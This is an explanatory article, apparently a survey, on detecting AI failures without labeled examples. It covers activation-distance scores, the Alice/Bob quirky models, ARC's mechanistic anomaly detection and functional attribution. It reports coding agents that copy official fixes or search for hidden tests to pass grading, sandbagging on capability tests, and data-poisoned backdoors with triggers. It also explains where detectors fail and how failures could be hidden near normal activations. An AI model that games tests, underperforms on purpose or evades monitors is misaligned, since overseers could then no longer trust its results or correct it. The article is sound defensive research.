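# Detecting AI failures without labeled examples of the failure

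## What it means to detect a failure nobody has labeled

Most programs that catch bad behavior learn from examples of it. Engineers train a spam filter on messages that people have marked as spam, then test it on other marked messages. For some AI failures, nobody has such examples, because the failure has not happened yet or nobody recognized it when it did. A detector for such a failure has to work without positive examples, which are cases known to contain the failure. It relies instead on structural signals, which are patterns a program can measure without a description of the failure, such as inconsistency between answers or distance from a model's normal internal state.

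A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. An agent asked to fix a known bug in a software project might find the official fix in the project's stored version history, copy it and pass every test in the automatic suite that decides whether it has succeeded. Its score would be the same as that of an agent that solved the problem. A monitor with a list of forbidden tricks would also miss the run if nobody had thought to list this one. Agents have done this on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed such an action to an AI judge, which classified it as routine. The judge identified the problem only after they gave it a report that described the trick.

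Adding the trick to the list helps only until a model finds another. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put leading models in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly all of them searched for it anyway, and some then tried more specialized methods, such as searching the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code.

### Four kinds of failure

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A model meets this definition if it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that its developers will release it, but simply getting a fact wrong does not count.

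A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can plant one by poisoning a small fraction of the training data. The trigger may be a codeword, a sentence structure, a line in the operator's standing instructions or a context such as a date.

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment leaves a way around the challenge, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy.

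In anomalous reasoning, a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that outputs "airplane" because it detects a checkerboard pattern rather than an airplane.

The checkerboard is also a backdoor trigger, so the four kinds overlap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats backdoors, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) as a single problem. In each, the behavior appears only under narrow conditions, and the person checking the model knows neither the conditions nor the behavior.

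Anomalous reasoning is the loosest of the four ideas. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict footage of a safe diamond either because the diamond will stay where it is or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag the tampering case from this difference in reasons, since the output is the same in both cases. Erik, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, acknowledges that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of what counts as a different reason, and calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem.

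Labels are missing for different reasons. With a backdoor, the attacker keeps the trigger secret, so ordinary testing never sets it off. With reward hacking, someone must first notice that a solution was unintended. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating in an evaluation when it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule, so a search for broken rules can miss it. Strategic deception is even harder to label, because a person can read the whole transcript and still be unsure whether the model was deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the label depends on claims about what a model believes and wants. For example, a model that lies after researchers put it in a fictional scenario may only be playing the part they gave it.

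### Activations, probes and scores

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, often thousands, so researchers can talk about the distance between two inputs inside a model, or a direction along which some property varies.

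A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a probe for French text would give a high total when the input is French and a low one otherwise. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far along that direction the input's activations lie.

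Whatever signal a detector uses, it gives each case a single score, and here a higher score means a more suspicious case. The detector flags every case that scores above a threshold. Recall is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags.

Suppose a detector scores five runs of the coding agent. Two are cheats, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are honest, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags one cheat and one honest run, which gives a recall of 1/2 and a false positive rate of 1/3. At 0.35, the detector catches both cheats, and the false positive rate is still 1/3. At 0.8, it flags no honest runs but misses one cheat.

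AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. In the example there are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a cheat with an honest run. The cheat at 0.9 beats all three honest runs. The cheat at 0.4 beats the runs at 0.3 and 0.1 and loses to the one at 0.7. The cheats win five of the six pairs, so

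AUROC = (3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 0.83.

A tie counts as half a win. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases the wrong way round.

The calculation and recall both depend on knowing which two runs were cheats. Measuring the false positive rate requires only normal cases, which are usually easy to get. An engineer with no positive examples can therefore choose a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable, but has no direct way to find out how many failures it misses.

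### Three levels of supervision

"Unlabeled" covers several situations, and they differ in how much the builder of a detector has to work with.

Often the builder has no positive examples but does have a trusted set, a collection of examples on which people believe the model behaves normally. This set defines "normal". In the setting of Keenan and colleagues, a defender has a finished model and a small trusted set of inputs and outputs, but knows nothing about the model's training. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output came from mechanisms at work in the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. Wen and colleagues use a sample of everyday traffic as their trusted set, reasoning that most requests to a live service are harmless.

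If a trusted set contains an unnoticed failure, the detector treats that failure as normal. If the set covers too little, harmless inputs look strange merely because they are new. Narrow coverage is hard to avoid, because people can vouch only for what they can check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests detectors under this limitation by restricting the trusted set to easy questions and having the detector judge hard ones.

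Sometimes the builder also has an unlabeled mixture, a set of cases that may contain both normal behavior and failures. Labeling the cases would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning, as Erik points out, but the mixture is useful even without labels. If its activations vary strongly in a direction in which the trusted set hardly varies, a group of failures may be the cause. Zhong and colleagues use no trusted set. They know only which model or which task each action came from, so they compare the groups and leave a human reviewer to decide whether an unusual pattern is misbehavior.

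Stand-in examples are labeled examples of a different or simpler failure, which the builder uses in place of the one of interest. For example, a researcher who wants to catch strategic deception might train a probe on lies that a model was instructed to tell. This case is borderline because the probe is trained by supervised learning on labeled failures. It belongs here because the failure that matters is still unlabeled. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, so anyone who trains a probe on simple lies has to hope that it will also detect strategic deception. They grant that this kind of generalization has worked in many areas of machine learning. But checking whether it works here would require the missing examples of strategic deception.

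Detectors trained without any labeled failures are usually still tested on stand-ins for real failures. Researchers train a model to have a known flaw, called a model organism, and measure whether the detector finds the flaw. Keenan and colleagues say backdoors are the common choice because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. Because researchers plant the backdoor's trigger, they know the right answer for every input and can compute recall and AUROC. It is less clear how well these scores measure the ability to detect deception. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that misbehaves when it sees a trigger phrase is deceiving anyone strategically or just executing a conditioned reflex.

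### When the detector looks, and at what

An online detector scores each input as it arrives, comparing it only with the trusted set. An offline detector receives a whole batch and can use patterns across it before scoring any input. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an offline detector is given labels showing which cases come from the trusted set and which come from the test data, but not which test cases are anomalous.

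The choice between offline and online detection depends on how much harm a single failure could do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) associates offline detection with situations where developers are content to collect failures as they arise and reduce their frequency over time. Dropping suspicious examples from a training set is one such use. Online detection suits high-stakes situations, where a system must catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. For example, an agent about to delete a company's records calls for online detection, because a batch analysis the next day would come too late.

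Detection methods also differ in what they examine. A run-time detector monitors a model in use and judges each query. Inspection at rest audits a finished model for hidden behavior before anyone relies on it. As Wen and colleagues observe, an audit of a whole model often leaves its owner with two options, to trust the model or discard it, while a run-time alarm lets a service set aside one suspicious query and keep answering the rest. An audit also covers only one version of a model, and services update their models often. But a run-time detector can react only once the trigger has arrived or the hack is under way. Haselhorst and colleagues instead look for a disposition to hack rewards in a model's activations on ordinary prompts, where there is no task to cheat on and no reward to win.

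Both of these teams use "offline" to mean an audit before deployment, not processing in batches. The term "at rest" avoids that confusion. Whether a detector works online or in batches is a separate question from whether it works at run time or at rest. The detector of Wen and colleagues works online at run time, while Haselhorst and colleagues inspect a model at rest by ranking a large batch of prompts.

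### What each signal takes for granted

Without positive examples, a detector has to rely on an assumption about failures to decide which patterns are suspicious. Work on backdoors has typically assumed that a rare codeword or pattern in the input causes the failure. Johnston and colleagues instead make a broader assumption, that anomalous cases are statistical outliers in the model's internal behavior. Zhong and colleagues assume only that misbehavior is more common in one group than in another. If every model under comparison cheated in the same way and equally often, no group would stand out and their method would flag nothing for a reviewer.

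| Structural signal | What it assumes about failures |
|---|---|
| Distance from normal activations | A failure produces activations far from those of the trusted set. |
| Attribution to trusted examples | A failure depends on the model's parameters in a way that no trusted example does. |
| Agreement between repeated or related answers | A faulty answer changes when someone asks again, or conflicts with the model's other answers. |
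| A truth direction found from contradictory statements | The model encodes true and false along one direction, even when its output is false, and no stronger feature hides it. |
| Shape of activations during deception | Different deceptions leave a common geometric pattern. |
| Difference from a reference model (a second model, believed clean) | The reference model lacks the failure and otherwise behaves much like the suspect model. |
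| Reasoning effort and gradients (the parameter changes that training on an answer would cause) | A hack takes less reasoning than an honest solution, or pulls the parameters in a different direction. |
| Differences between groups of agents | The failure is more common in one group than in the others. |

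## Measuring how far internal activations stray from normal

The simplest detectors treat "normal" as a region in the space of activations. An engineer runs the model on every example in the trusted set and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. The result is a cloud of points, one per example. The detector treats a new input as suspicious if its activations are far from the cloud.

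Plain distance from the center is a poor measure of "far", because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the trusted set's own spread as its unit. The engineer computes the mean μ, which is the center of the cloud, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. An input with activations x then gets the score

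D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The term x − μ is the displacement from the center, and the superscript T transposes it into a row so that the product is a single number. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks the displacement in directions where trusted examples vary a lot and stretches it where they vary little.

Suppose a model has only two activations. On the trusted set they average zero, have variances of 4 and 0.25, and are uncorrelated. The formula reduces to D = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25). An input with activations (3, 0) scores √(9/4) = 1.5, while an input with activations (0, 3) scores √(9/0.25) = 6. Both lie 3 units from the center, but trusted examples often fall that far out along the first axis and almost never along the second.

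Suppose a real failure lands at (1, 0.1). Its score is √(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.54. If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, about 86% of normal cases score higher, so any threshold low enough to catch this failure would flag them too. The formula is working correctly, but the failure doesn't look unusual in these two activations.

Accounting for correlations lets the method catch odd combinations of ordinary values. If two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an input at (2, 2) scores about 2.1, while an input at (2, −2) scores about 8.9 because the two activations usually rise together.

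Real layers have thousands of activations, which causes two difficulties. The first is estimating the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 activations and has no inverse if the trusted set has fewer examples than activations. Engineers get around this by keeping only the directions in which the trusted set varies most, by ignoring correlations, or by pulling the estimate toward a simpler matrix. The second difficulty is that ordinary variation across many directions can hide a large shift in one. With 100 uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1, a typical trusted example scores about √100 = 10, because small deviations in every direction add up. A failure that shifts the activations by three standard deviations in one direction raises the typical score only to √109 ≈ 10.4, which is well within the normal range.

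### Variants of the score

Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted activations as a single cloud. If half the trusted prompts are in French and half in English, the activations may form two clusters, and a point midway between them gets a low score even though no trusted example is near it. The local outlier factor avoids this by keeping all the trusted activations and comparing how densely they are packed around the new input with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbors. The midpoint gets a high score because trusted activations are sparser around it than around its neighbors.

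Another variant replaces raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Johnston and colleagues scored each test input by counting its active features that had never been active on the trusted set. An input with three such features scores 3, even if its activations look ordinary overall.

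Attribution patching measures what the activations do to the answer. For a yes-or-no question, let S be the difference between the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No". An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. To find out how much a head contributes, an engineer could replace its output a with its average output ā and rerun the model, but that takes a separate run for every head. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

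ΔS ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a.

The gradient ∂S/∂a is the rate at which S changes as each number in a changes. The engineer puts the estimated effects of all the heads in a layer into one list and scores that list by Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor.

When a whole batch of inputs is available, a score called quantum entropy can reduce the dilution. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds the direction in which the batch varies most. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that one direction. In the example with 100 directions, suppose half the batch consists of failures shifted by 3. The variance in the affected direction rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to detect. If only one case in a thousand is a failure, the variance rises to about 1.009, which can't be distinguished from noise.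 *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses this problem for attacks hidden in ordinary traffic. It tests whether a batch's activations differ from an attack-free reference set and identifies the features that account for the difference.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Much of the evidence on these scores comes from one family of model organisms, the 96 "quirky" models described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. A team from EleutherAI and the University of Washington built them in 2023 by fine-tuning each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. A quirky model answers as correctly as it can when the prompt mentions Alice, but follows a faulty rule when the prompt mentions Bob.

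Bob's rules are meant to be plausible mistakes. For example, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, so he is right about Tokyo and wrong about Sydney. He accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with the first digit increased by one. He judges whether a book or product review is positive by checking it against a list of 2,000 positive words.

The 2023 detector used probe outputs rather than raw activations. The team trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions, combined the probes' outputs into one short list per input, and computed the Mahalanobis distance of that list from the trusted examples. The trusted examples were all Alice's easy questions, and the detector had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. With the best kinds of probe, its AUROC averaged 0.95, and it was close to perfect on almost every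 task where the two characters actually behaved differently.

The test was flawed, though, because every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained the name Bob, and real failures are unlikely to have such an obvious marker. EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking which name was present.

Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used 12 other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. A detector could no longer succeed by flagging every unfamiliar name, because all the names in the test were unfamiliar. The team fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how well each detector separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

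Mahalanobis distance on activations achieved a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B (one layer) | Llama 3.1 8B (all layers combined) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 (rule not learned) | 0.96 |
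| City population | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 (rule not learned) |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.73 | 0.53 (rule not learned) |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Science questions | 0.38 | 0.37 (rule not learned) |

The two headline figures are not strictly comparable. Mistral's is the average of the eight tasks in its column other than subtraction, and it uses only the layer with the best average results, which nobody could pick without labeled failures. Llama's covers all ten tasks and combines the scores from every layer. On the same eight tasks, with its own best layer, Llama averages 0.72, so the gap between the models remains when both are measured the same way.

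Some of the detector's weak results on Llama come from failed fine-tuning. On three tasks, Llama did not learn to treat Bob-like prompts differently, so there was no anomaly to find. Without those tasks, the detector's average on Llama rises to about 0.86. The science questions have an additional problem because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", so even Alice's answers looked nothing like the trusted set.

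The detector performed at about chance on population and sentiment, which is harder to excuse because Llama did learn Bob's rules for both. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging and concluded that a model can develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect.

Access to the whole test batch helped on some tasks. Quantum entropy, which uses the batch, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Llama, it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.79 on the sentiment task, but only from 0.49 to 0.54 on the population task. The test data also favored batch methods, because Bob-like prompts were common and all followed one rule within each task, so they had a good chance of forming a single group. EleutherAI noted that a batch may help little if every failure is of a new kind.

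### How much of the score came from the name

Johnston and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral with the original two names and again with the larger set. With more names, the scores fell or stayed level on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks they fell a lot. EleutherAI saw a similar drop with the 2023 detector. This drop was surprising because that detector's probes were trained to predict answers, and a good probe for that purpose should ignore the name in the prompt.

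Bob's rules had not changed, so the earlier detectors had most likely succeeded partly because of the name and only partly because of the faulty reasoning.

The larger set of names probably does not remove this problem entirely. The rule a quirky model follows depends on the name, so its activations must carry some signal for "Bob-like name", and a detector can respond to that signal whatever the model does next. Mistral's result on modular addition suggests that this happens, because the detector separated the two groups of prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 even though the model had not learned Bob's rule for the task.

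Another result is consistent with the same suspicion. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they give different answers. A detector that responds to Bob-like names would produce this pattern, but so would one that works as intended, since it should flag Bob's unusual reasoning even when he happens to be right.

Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, both generated as stand-in examples, and used its output as the suspicion score. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, doing well on city populations (0.91) and hemispheres (0.84) but worse than guessing on addition (0.41). Perhaps wrong beliefs about cities resemble popular misconceptions more than wrong sums do. Anthropic's probes for models with planted backdoors, which inspired the method, had worked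 much better.

### Why several detectors can be little better than one

When one activation-based detector misses a failure, another is unlikely to catch it. Johnston and colleagues compared AUROC scores across tasks and layers and found a correlation of 0.97 between Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, and of 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and the count of new autoencoder features. Because these are correlations between overall scores, they show that if one method fails on a task, the others very likely will too, but not that the methods flag the same inputs.

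The common cause appears to be the distance between the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice and average Bob activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Computing the ratio requires labeled failures, so an engineer can't use it to tell in advance whether a detector will work.

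Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. It was somewhat worse overall, but it sometimes worked where activations failed. On the task where Mistral decides whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attribution features.

Even so, simple ways of combining the two did not help on average. In EleutherAI's experiments on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations alone scored 0.871, compared with 0.850 for joining both sets of features into one list and 0.843 for averaging the two suspicion scores. Averaging raised the score on the sentence task from 0.57 to 0.91, but losses on the other tasks outweighed that gain. Choosing the better signal for each task could improve the results, but knowing which to choose in advance would again require labeled failures.

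### Tests on larger models in 2026

A test on six models by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, suggests that anomalies get easier to detect as models improve. Llama's results had raised the opposite worry, because it did worse than Mistral despite being more capable. The six models had between 1.5 billion and 26 billion parameters. The researchers fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model, then tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks on the model's safety training. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the smallest model and between 0.84 and 0.91 on the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

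The method would be less useful in practice than those scores suggest. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe cases, Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe ones on the five larger models. A linear probe trained on labeled unsafe examples caught 91% to 96%. Harmful content was also easier to detect in one respect than Bob's faulty reasoning, because it changes what the text is about. Success at flagging hateful language is therefore weak evidence that the same method would flag a deceptive answer to an ordinary question.

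Chen and colleagues also proposed a detector designed to handle the large number of dimensions. It converts activations into autoencoder features, sorts the safe examples into clusters, and keeps only the features that are active most often. The score is the distance to the nearest cluster's center. They reason that similar inputs share most of their active features, so a cluster of safe examples varies along far fewer directions than the feature space contains. In Llama 3 8B, a typical cluster needed only 22 directions to account for 90% of its variance, out of 16,384 features. On the five larger models, the detector averaged 0.904, slightly above the 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance.

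The new detector did badly when harmless inputs were unfamiliar. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of benign text that the safe set lacked, everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help, the AUROC on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.39. On three of the six models the AUROC dropped below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless cases as more suspicious than harmful ones. Adjusting the detector's score separately for each cluster brought the AUROC back above 0.96 on every model. But the adjustment used 1% of the unsafe data, with labels, and 1% of the new benign data, so it can't be made without examples of unsafe inputs.

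Results are stronger for planted backdoors. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measured how activations change from each layer to the next. They reason that a trigger abruptly changes the model's processing partway through its layers. To score each layer, they subtract the average change on trusted inputs, divide each component by its standard deviation, and take the length of the resulting vector. This is Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between activations. They then combine the layers' scores into one number using a second Mahalanobis distance, which does include correlations. Because a model has only a few dozen layers, 200 clean examples are enough to fit this second distance.

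Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, trigger and planted behavior, using four models of up to 14 billion parameters. On two of the models, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs got past the detector on average. The false positive rate was between 12% and 16%, above their 10% target, so roughly one ordinary request in seven would get a refusal or a fallback message.

In two of the 56 combinations, the detector missed about 77% of triggered inputs. These backdoored models also misbehaved on clean inputs, and their activations on clean and triggered inputs nearly overlapped. Min and colleagues left both cases out of their main averages because the method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant until triggered. Including them raises the average share of missed triggered inputs from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama 3 8B, and from 1.3% to 6.8% on the largest model. An owner who has only a suspect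 model and 200 supposedly clean examples may be unable to tell that the assumption has failed.

The same detector's performance can also depend heavily on context. Min and colleagues hid malicious code in material that a model had to process. When the material was an email, where code looks out of place, the detector caught every case. When it was a programming question, the detector caught only 43% of cases on Llama 3 8B, but still caught all of them on the 14-billion-parameter model. Code among other code may not look unusual enough to detect, like the failure at (1, 0.1).

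*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the distance to reward hacking. It works inside a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and measures how far the answers move from those the language model gave before it was trained on the scores. GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the evaluation covers only hacks that GPT-4 could recognize.

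In all of these tests, nobody deliberately set how far the failures' activations were from normal. An attacker who controls the training can make them close to normal. Keenan and colleagues argue that methods based on a model's internal space are vulnerable to failures being hidden this way, and they instead test whether trusted examples can explain the output.

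## Testing whether trusted examples explain an output

The idea of explaining an output by its usual reasons goes back to the vault thought experiment, which Paul Christiano wrote up for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, based on joint work with Mark Xu. In every trusted case, the model predicts footage of a diamond staying in place because the diamond itself stays in place. Light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the last.

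If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted footage is the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the atoms did not stay where they were. The footage matches only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built something that reflects light the same way. Even a replica accurate to the last atom would not restore the usual explanation. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because everyday disturbances are too weak to change it, but the robber caused an enormous disturbance and carefully undid its effects.

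### Usual and unusual reasons

The general definition starts with a number f(x) that describes the model's output on an input x, and its average E[f] over the trusted set. On a new input x*, the output deviates from the average by f(x*) − E[f]. Christiano proposes to divide this deviation into two parts:

f(x*) − E[f] = (what the usual reasons explain) + (what they do not explain).

The usual reasons for a deviation in f are those that make f vary across the trusted set. In a mechanistic anomaly, a large part of the deviation comes from something else.

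For example, say a vault has ten cameras, and f is the number that the model predicts will show the diamond. In 60% of trusted cases, the diamond stays and all ten cameras show it. In the rest, its owner takes it out and none do. Across the trusted cases, f averages 6 and varies only with the diamond's position. On a new input, f is 10, a deviation of +4. If the model predicts that the diamond will stay, the diamond's position explains the whole +4. If the model predicts that a robber will take the diamond and play old footage to the cameras, the position alone would give f = 0, a deviation of −6, and the tampering accounts for the other +10.

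An ordinary outlier test on f would not flag a value of 10, since that is the most common value in the trusted set. Testing the activations for outliers comes closer, but ARC's Eric Neyman points out in the talk *Heuristic Arguments* that a simple version of this test ignores how much each direction affects the model's behavior. Conversely, footage under strange lighting may be an outlier even though the model predicts it from the diamond's position as usual.

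The definition needs a way to decide which reasons count as usual when the trusted set may contain a few bad cases. Christiano picks a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior might be the full set of good reasons. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

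Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to take it, in 9.5% because a lock held, and in 0.5% because of unnoticed tampering. With ε at 1%, a set of reasons can leave out tampering but not the lock, so the detector flags tampering and accepts the lock. But if 20 different kinds of lock share the 9.5% equally, each accounts for less than 0.5%, and the detector flags all of them.

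Good behavior for a new reason is a more serious source of false alarms. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, and the AI later foils a real robbery with a clever trap. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that doesn't appear in the trusted set. Christiano acknowledges that the detector may flag the trap as readily as it flags tampering. One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defense, the diamond's presence explains the normal readings from both the camera and the plate, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. As of 2022, ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

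### What a heuristic explanation would have to be

To apply the definition, a program needs an explanation of the model's behavior that it can compare with each new case. ARC wants a heuristic explanation, which estimates the behavior by deduction from the model's weights (the numbers set during training). This is weaker than a proof, and a better argument can later overturn it, but ARC does not expect anyone to prove how a large model behaves.

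ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between deduction and testing. Suppose an explanation predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A tester would conclude that the average is about 1. A deductive estimator would count only those 100 inputs and raise its estimate to 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because nothing known about the network's structure implies that the other inputs behave the same way. This caution matters if a model might behave well only during testing.

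Deduction can also estimate the probability of events too rare to test for. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

An algorithm would use these explanations to answer questions about the network. An explanation could be as large as the network itself, and ARC does not expect people to be able to read it. The algorithm should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time. ARC requires this on average over many questions, since an explanation of a single quantity could just contain the answer.

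By 2026, ARC had achieved this for some simple systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for wide, untrained networks with random weights, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve it. For trained models, ARC plans to build up the explanation during training. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC described the goal as one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network of that size. ARC had earlier expected to accept some facts about a network without explanation, such as the value of a queen to a chess model. But it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" should not also count as such a fact. ARC now aims to explain everything the network computes.

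Anomaly detection itself has made less progress. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC reports that it is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned that year as executive director, puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In *Returning to ARC*, he adds that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

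### Scoring an output by how losses move together

Keenan and colleagues have a method that works today because it doesn't require an explanation. They make small random changes to the model's weights and record the loss on each answer, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. If the model handles two inputs the same way, a change that affects one answer should also affect the other, so their losses should rise and fall together.

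The method adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how much a training example affects a model's behavior elsewhere. The classical formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training example and ∇φ is the gradient of the behavior of interest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. Large networks have far too many weights for anyone to compute H in full, and it usually has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the matrix by measuring how two losses vary together across many slightly altered copies of the model.

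Keenan and colleagues made two changes, since a defender may have neither the training data nor the correct answers. They compare the new output with trusted examples instead of training examples, and they compute every loss against the model's own answer. They call the result functional attribution. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each trusted example and to the new input.
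2. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines a small step that lowers the loss on a separate batch of clean examples, a pull back toward the original weights, and random noise.
3. Compute the loss on every recorded answer with the altered weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 1,000 times or more, to get a long list of losses for each answer.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new answer's list and each trusted list, then average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

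With only four changes to the weights, the losses on a trusted example might be 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the losses on a new answer are 1.1, 2.0, 3.2 and 3.9, they rise in step with the trusted ones. The correlation is the sum of the products of the two lists' deviations from their means, divided by a term that removes their scale:

r = 4.8 / √(5 × 4.65) ≈ 0.995.

Another answer has losses of 2, 3, 3 and 2. The products of the deviations are 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, which add up to zero, so the correlation is 0. If the other trusted examples gave similar results, the detector would accept the first answer and flag the second.

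Losses on anomalous answers tend to vary more, which can inflate raw covariance, so Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default. They also tried concordance, a stricter measure that falls when two lists differ in level or scale. For example, losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a correlation of 1 with the trusted losses above but a concordance of only 0.4. For image classifiers, they average the scores within each class of trusted images and keep the highest average, because the losses on a normal picture of an airplane should rise and fall with those on other airplanes, but not necessarily with those on frogs.

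### Do hidden mechanisms sit in flat directions?

Keenan and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works. A small change to the weights greatly increases the loss on trusted examples in some directions, called sharp, and barely affects it in others, called flat. Planting a backdoor along sharp directions would worsen the model's ordinary answers, which routine testing would reveal. A backdoor that escapes notice should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

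If g and g′ are the gradients of two losses, their covariance is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′,

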